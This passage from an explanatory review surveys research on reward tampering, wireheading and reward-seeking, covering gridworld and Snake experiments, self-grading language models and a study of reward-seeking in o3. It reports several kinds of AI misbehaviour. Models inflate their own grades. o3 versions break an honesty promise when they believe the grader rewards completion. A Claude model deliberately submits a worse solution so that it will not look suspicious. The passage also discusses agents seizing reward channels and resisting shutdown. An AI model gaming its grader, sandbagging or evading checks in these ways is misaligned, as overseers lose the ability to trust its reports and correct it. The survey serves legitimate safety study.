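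The design makes BoMAI much less useful. BoMAI can't act on the world directly, so people get from it only what the operator can understand and carry out. Because it aims to convince the operator, its answers will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. The algorithm is also hopelessly impractical, because it has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The short horizon doesn't limit what BoMAI can learn from, however. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent can use everything it has learned in earlier episodes while caring only about the reward in the present one.

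He also warned that an agent may be able to tamper with the horizon itself. An agent that maximises its reward until a clock signals the end of the hour may try to break the clock. Designers would then have to consider how long that would take, which is probably much less time than taking over the world.

An agent with a short horizon can still take large risks. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that must stop when a budget of accumulated reward runs out. In its example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give and 10 units of its user's goodwill remaining. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100, for an average of 4.5. But the assistant can lose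 only the 10 it has, so it has no incentive to avoid any further loss that falls on the user. With its losses capped at 10, the moderate answer is worth 8 on average and the detailed one 9, so it chooses the riskier, detailed answer.

### Myopic training

*MONA* (2025) adapts the idea of a short horizon to the training of practical systems. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the system's future prospects:

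$$r = r^I + r^A.$$

The system learns to maximise this sum for the current action only. It can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer. A strategy that works only in a way the overseer doesn't understand gets no extra approval at any step, so training doesn't favour it.

The effect of myopic training on wireheading depends on how many steps the wireheading takes. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per step, and seizing the reward channel takes ten unrewarded steps, followed by a permanent reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 90.4 for the takeover and 80 for honest work, so an ordinary agent seizes the channel. Under myopic training, each of the ten steps has to be worthwhile by itself, and an overseer who sees what is happening won't approve them. If a single action can overwrite the reward, myopia offers no protection,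 because even an agent with γ = 0 prefers 1 to 0.8. The agent could also overwrite the approval score if it arrives by the same channel as the reward. *MONA* presents the method as a way to exchange multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking, which is easier to deal with.

The drawback is that the system plans only as well as its overseer can judge. A good first move towards a distant goal earns nothing extra if the overseer can't see how it helps. Because the system gives no weight to later rewards, it has no reason of its own to protect itself from a shutdown that comes after its current reward. But if overseers tend to approve of actions that keep the system running, because a running system looks more useful to them, training could still teach it to protect itself.

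## What experiments with trained agents show

The theory assumes that an agent follows its best policy, but a trained agent may never find that policy, because it starts out acting mostly at random and changes in response to the rewards it happens to get. Researchers have given several kinds of agent a way to wirehead, and most of the agents used it, including some that could have earned more by doing their task. None of these experiments gave a wireheading agent a way to prolong its own existence, so there is little evidence on whether such an agent would do so.

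### Planners in a maze

Majha and colleagues knew of only one earlier demonstration, in *AIXIjs*. In it, an agent that approximates AIXI searches a small grid for a tile that dispenses reward. The grid also contains a blue tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10^16, the largest number the software can safely use. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the blue tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the blue tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same reward.

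The theory predicts this result for an agent whose reward is saturated and under no threat. Nothing in the grid could end the agent's reward, so no action could make it more secure. But the demonstration is a weak test of the theory, because the software explicitly calculates expected reward and the agent presumably starts with a correct model of what the blue tile does.

Majha and colleagues added three variants, on grids from 7 to 20 tiles wide. In one, the tile changes the reward function so that every state gives the maximum. In the other two, the agent's reward depends on what it observes, and the tile makes it see gold everywhere, either by replacing the observations or by changing the function that produces them. The agents sometimes missed the opportunity, but they wireheaded consistently once Majha and colleagues set the planning horizon high enough. (The results section shows example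 runs and gives no success rates.)

In Africa and Ting's lemma, an agent's patience doesn't affect whether it wireheads, because it can do so from any state. In these grids the agent has to walk to the tile first, and a planner with a short horizon doesn't look far enough ahead to count the walk as worthwhile.

### A drug in the game of Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) studied an agent that learns by trial and error to play Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a grid eating seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. A seed gives a reward of r and makes the snake one cell longer. They added a "drug" fruit that gives a reward of kr and makes the snake u cells longer. A longer snake is harder to keep alive, so the drug is a milder version of the fatal dose, giving more reward now but probably shortening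 the snake's life.

They call the agent addicted if it prefers the drug even though the drug leaves it with a worse future. Let V be the value of the agent's position after a seed and V/l its value after the drug, with l above 1. The agent prefers the drug if

$$kr + \frac{\gamma V}{l} > r + \gamma V \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad V < \frac{(k-1)\,r}{\gamma(1-1/l)}.$$

To find a condition that guarantees addiction, they replace V with the highest score the game allows, which is r for every cell that the snake doesn't fill at the start. On an n × n grid with a snake of initial length L₀, this gives

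$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0.$$

They also require k/u to be below 1, so that the drug gives less reward than seeds do for each cell of added length.

Behzadan and colleagues used an 8 × 8 grid, a snake that started with 4 cells, and γ = 0.9. With these values, the right-hand side is 60 and k has to be above 55. They describe their run with k = 6 and u = 8 as meeting both conditions, but its left-hand side is only 5/0.9, or about 5.6. The mistake may not matter much, because the condition is far stricter than necessary. Every future seed is given full value in the condition, while the agent discounts them. If the snake eats a seed every five steps, V is only about 1.6r, and k = 6 is more than enough to make the drug attractive. Any addiction comes from the discount, because the designers want the highest total score, but the agent gives a seed 20 steps further away only 12% as much weight.

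Behzadan and colleagues compared this run with one where k = 1.5 and u = 4, and with a baseline in which the drug did nothing. They trained each kind of agent 20 times. The agents with an active drug scored lower than the baseline and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents had settled on a mediocre policy that better exploration might fix. The results are weak evidence of addiction, partly because the comparison favours the baseline agents, which could eat the drug by accident without growing.

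The fruit also differs from the drugs in A. David Redish's 2004 neuroscience model, which inspired the study. In that model, a drug produces a surge in the brain's learning signal that no prediction can cancel, so the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising. The fruit in Snake is just a larger reward, which the agent can learn to predict exactly. The game itself awards it, so the agent is not tampering with its reward channel. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports much stronger drug-seeking. Turning up an "addiction" setting raised drug occupancy, presumably the share of time spent at the drug, from 0 to between 0.63 and 0.78, while the agents moved around about as much as before. But the experimenters set the strength of the addiction, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce it.

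### A capped reward that agents exploit anyway

Chase Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* tests agents that can tamper with a reward whose total is provably capped. With this cap, abandoning the task is a bad strategy even for maximizing that reward, but most agents still failed the task.

The agents live in small grid worlds. In DoorKey they must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor they must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. If they succeed, they get a task reward between 0.1 and 1, which is higher the faster they finish. They also have three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and stays between 0 and 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, and picking up the key or opening the door lowers the corresponding need to 0.

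The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. In each step the agent gets a reward equal to the fall in D, which is negative if the needs have grown. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\cdots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T\le 0.75.$$

With discounting, the return from the needs is

$$G = D_0-(1-\gamma)\left(D_1+\gamma D_2+\cdots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\right)-\gamma^{T-1}D_T.$$

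Drives are never negative, so the terms after D₀ can only lower the total. The cap of 0.75 therefore holds for every discount factor and every policy. It applies to the total for the whole episode, while the cap in most of the theory applies to each step.

Metoyer then added an action that sets all three needs to 0. The agent gets the whole current drive as a reward for taking this action, so taking it at the start gives a reward of 0.75. Later uses give very little. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent takes the action again ten steps later, it gets about 0.012, which only returns what it lost while the needs were growing.

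Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales these differences within each small batch of experience. Each run had about two million steps, and Metoyer counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in the last tenth of training:

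| Task and settings | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, growth 1/160, normalised | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/160, not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/40, normalised | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/40, not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, growth 1/160, normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across all DoorKey runs, the reset action cut the number solved from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. It also made agents with needs perform worse than agents without them. With normalisation, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while those with needs growing at 1/160 and a reset action solved it in 1 of 20.

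### Why this is a failure of learning

An agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75. An agent that presses once at the start and then walks to the goal gets the 0.75 immediately and, on a typical DoorKey layout, about 0.8 more from the task after discounting. To check this, Metoyer searched for the shortest solution on 200 layouts of each task and replayed it with the needs switched on. In the settings where agents had a reset action, a route with one or two presses always returned at least 1.46. In a separate calculation on a smaller grid, the best policy presses once if the needs grow at 1/160 and twice if they grow at 1/40, and reaches the goal in both cases.

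When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the DoorKey layouts, they scored only 0.69 to 0.72, less than half of what they could have scored. Ring and Orseau's agent uses the delusion box because no alternative gives more reward, whereas Metoyer's agents passed up a better policy that was available from the start.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, and they did not press compulsively as Olds's rats did. An agent that picked among the seven actions at random would press in 14% of steps. When the needs grew slowly, these agents pressed in 6% of steps in normalised runs and 10% in the other runs. When the needs grew faster, the figures were 27% and 19%. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

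The agents' episodes lasted 607 to 635 steps on average, close to the limit of 640, because the agents hadn't learned to go to the goal, which would have ended the episode. This could look like an attempt to keep the reward going, but the total reward from the needs is capped, so a longer episode gave them nothing extra.

Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting almost at random already presses often enough to collect most of the 0.75. Each press brings relief at once, whereas the reward for the goal is rare, so the frequent relief may keep the agent from learning from its occasional successes. The training logs fit this explanation. Half of the 80 agents first reached the goal within about 27,000 steps, and all but one reached it at some point. However, 77 did not learn to reach it regularly, and only 7 of those had partly learned to before their performance declined.

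A small charge for pressing fixed the problem. Metoyer tried several costs in DoorKey, with normalisation and a growth rate of 1/160:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

On the smaller grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. This threshold is far below 0.75 because the key and the door relieve the same needs on the way to the goal, so pressing adds very little. Metoyer had expected learners to be less sensitive to the penalty and predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1. All 20 did, though they learned more slowly than agents without a reset action. The penalty works because it is subtracted from the task reward, which the reset action can't change. An agent that controlled its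 whole reward channel could overwrite the penalty too.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether a reward found by automated search would hold up better than a hand-designed one. The search adjusted twelve numbers that define four needs, and favoured rewards that helped agents learn two tasks. The selected reward also helped on a third task not used in the search, although agents solved that task in only 4 of 20 runs. Metoyer then added a free reset action. This action had not existed during the search, which could only remove weaknesses that appeared in its own tasks. Agents solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs without the reset action and in 4 of 20 with it. With the action available, they collected 0.637 of the possible 0.640 per episode from their needs.

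Both papers are preprints by a single author and use the same learning algorithm, so the later one isn't an independent replication. The grids are small, and the agents can always reach the reset action. Metoyer also never varied the setting that encourages agents to keep acting at random, which could matter a great deal because the failed policies are nearly random. But Metoyer wrote down most predictions before training and reports the failures, including 9 of the 23 hypotheses in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The later paper has a public, timestamped record of when its predictions were fixed, while for the earlier one readers have to rely on Metoyer's account.

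### Discounting and the missing test of survival

One of the failed predictions in *Satisfied, Not Solving* concerns the discount factor. In some DoorKey runs without a reset action, agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly, because each pickup relieves a need. Metoyer calls this farming. Agents farmed in none of the runs when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but in 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Like tampering at the expense of the task, farming is a losing strategy. Farming agents kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, and at a growth rate of 1/20 they received between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs.

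Metoyer had tried to predict farming with a formula based on how much discounted drive the agent saves by repeating the pickup. The discount factor, γ, is central to the theory. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 shortened the effective horizon from 100 steps to 20 and cut the formula's estimate of the temptation from 0.76 to 0.28. Metoyer therefore expected no more than 2 of 10 runs to farm, but 7 did, the same number as at γ = 0.99. Turning off normalisation, a technical detail of training that the theory doesn't mention, had a far larger effect. Agents farmed in 27 of 60 runs with normalisation on and in 0 of 60 with it off.

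With only ten runs at each value of γ, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also could not show how discounting affects wireheading, because the agents had no reset action, or survival, because they could not die.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies the discount factor, the way episodes end or the death reward for an agent that can tamper with its reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' imitation experiments showed that the value assigned to the end of an episode can change what trained agents do, but those agents couldn't alter their own reward. In Snake, the agent can die but can't tamper with its reward, and Behzadan and colleagues used only one discount factor.

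Such an experiment could check the theory's predictions. For instance, an agent that can remove a 1% hazard by building for ten unrewarded steps should build at γ = 0.99 but keep stimulating itself at γ = 0.95. Metoyer's results suggest that a real learner might not reliably do either, especially if stimulation is easy to find by accident and the benefits of building arrive late. The test would take little compute in a small grid. The four pre-registered rounds of *Satisfied, Not Solving* took 12.8 hours on one desktop computer.

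### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their lemma on two language models with seven to eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. (An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries.) Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

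| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward. In the summarisation task, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

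Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. The models were badly overconfident even when inflating the grade did not increase their reward, and control over the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest. Africa and Ting suspect that an ambiguous task makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive because the model is less likely to earn one honestly.

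These models were in a different position from Metoyer's agents because the quality of their answers has no effect on the reward under Selfgrade. The best policy is therefore to award a grade of 1 and write anything. Training worked as the lemma predicts. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades, and Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward. But a correct sum added nothing to Mistral's reward. Mistral may already have been able to add before training, which gave it no incentive to stop answering correctly.

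The experiment also shows how saturation can stop an agent from learning. The training algorithm compares each reward with a running average. Once that average is 0.95, a perfect grade exceeds it by only 0.05, which leaves little to reinforce. Each round consists of one answer and one grade, and the model's choices don't affect how many rounds follow, so it has no future reward to protect.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

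AIXI seeks reward by definition, and the agent in *AIXIjs* does so because its software calculates expected reward before every move. A trained neural network need not contain such a calculation. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, so a network may pick up keys because doing so earlier led to reward, without representing reward at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, citing a 2022 essay by Alex Turner. They also mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. If someone gave that agent access to its reward channel, it would presumably keep running to the right.

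This is a serious objection to applying the theory to trained systems. An agent that doesn't represent reward has no reason to look for a delusion box or to protect one. The experiments with learning agents don't refute the objection, because an agent could find the exploit without looking for it, and training could then reinforce it. An agent acting at random in Metoyer's grid presses the reset action about 91 times in a full episode, and a model under Selfgrade has to give itself some grade in every round. To show that an agent values reward itself, researchers would have to check whether the agent seeks out a way of tampering that training never reinforced.

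*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* takes the opposite view, claiming that a trained agent keeps acting to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even if nobody delivers any after training. It compares an AI rewarded for satisfying many kinds of request to a bear that does tricks for fish, and that no longer needs the tricks once it finds it can take the fish. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that has learned that its tasks all end in reward. But it assumes that the agent anticipates reward, which is the point in dispute.

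Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reply with a measurement. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. To measure this dependence, they further train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy reads that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reads the reverse. They then put both copies in the same situation. If the model only follows habits, the two copies should behave alike.

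The prompt did not state the grader's preference, because models often recognise such statements as a test. When told that the grader and user had conflicting preferences, for example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. In one task the model promises its supervisor to be honest and then finds that it can finish only by breaking the promise:

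| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards completion, so it may already have assumed this. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of beliefs about the grader also tended to grow during training, although the strength of the trend varied. The influence of beliefs about other authorities, such as users, changed little when the grader wasn't involved. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, training the model to cheat on its tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

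This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, that training never produces agents which act on beliefs about reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic about newer models. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. A Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But reward-seeking varies with the situation, so Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

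Wanting a grader's approval also differs from wanting to control the reward channel for as long as possible. A model that cares only about its grade for the present task would resemble an agent with γ = 0 that treats each task as one step, and it would have no reason to prevent a shutdown after the grade arrives. Another model might please its graders to avoid being modified, because it has some further goal. That model already has a reason to stay in existence, and the reason need not weaken if its designers lower the cap or the discount factor used in training. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't tell these cases apart.
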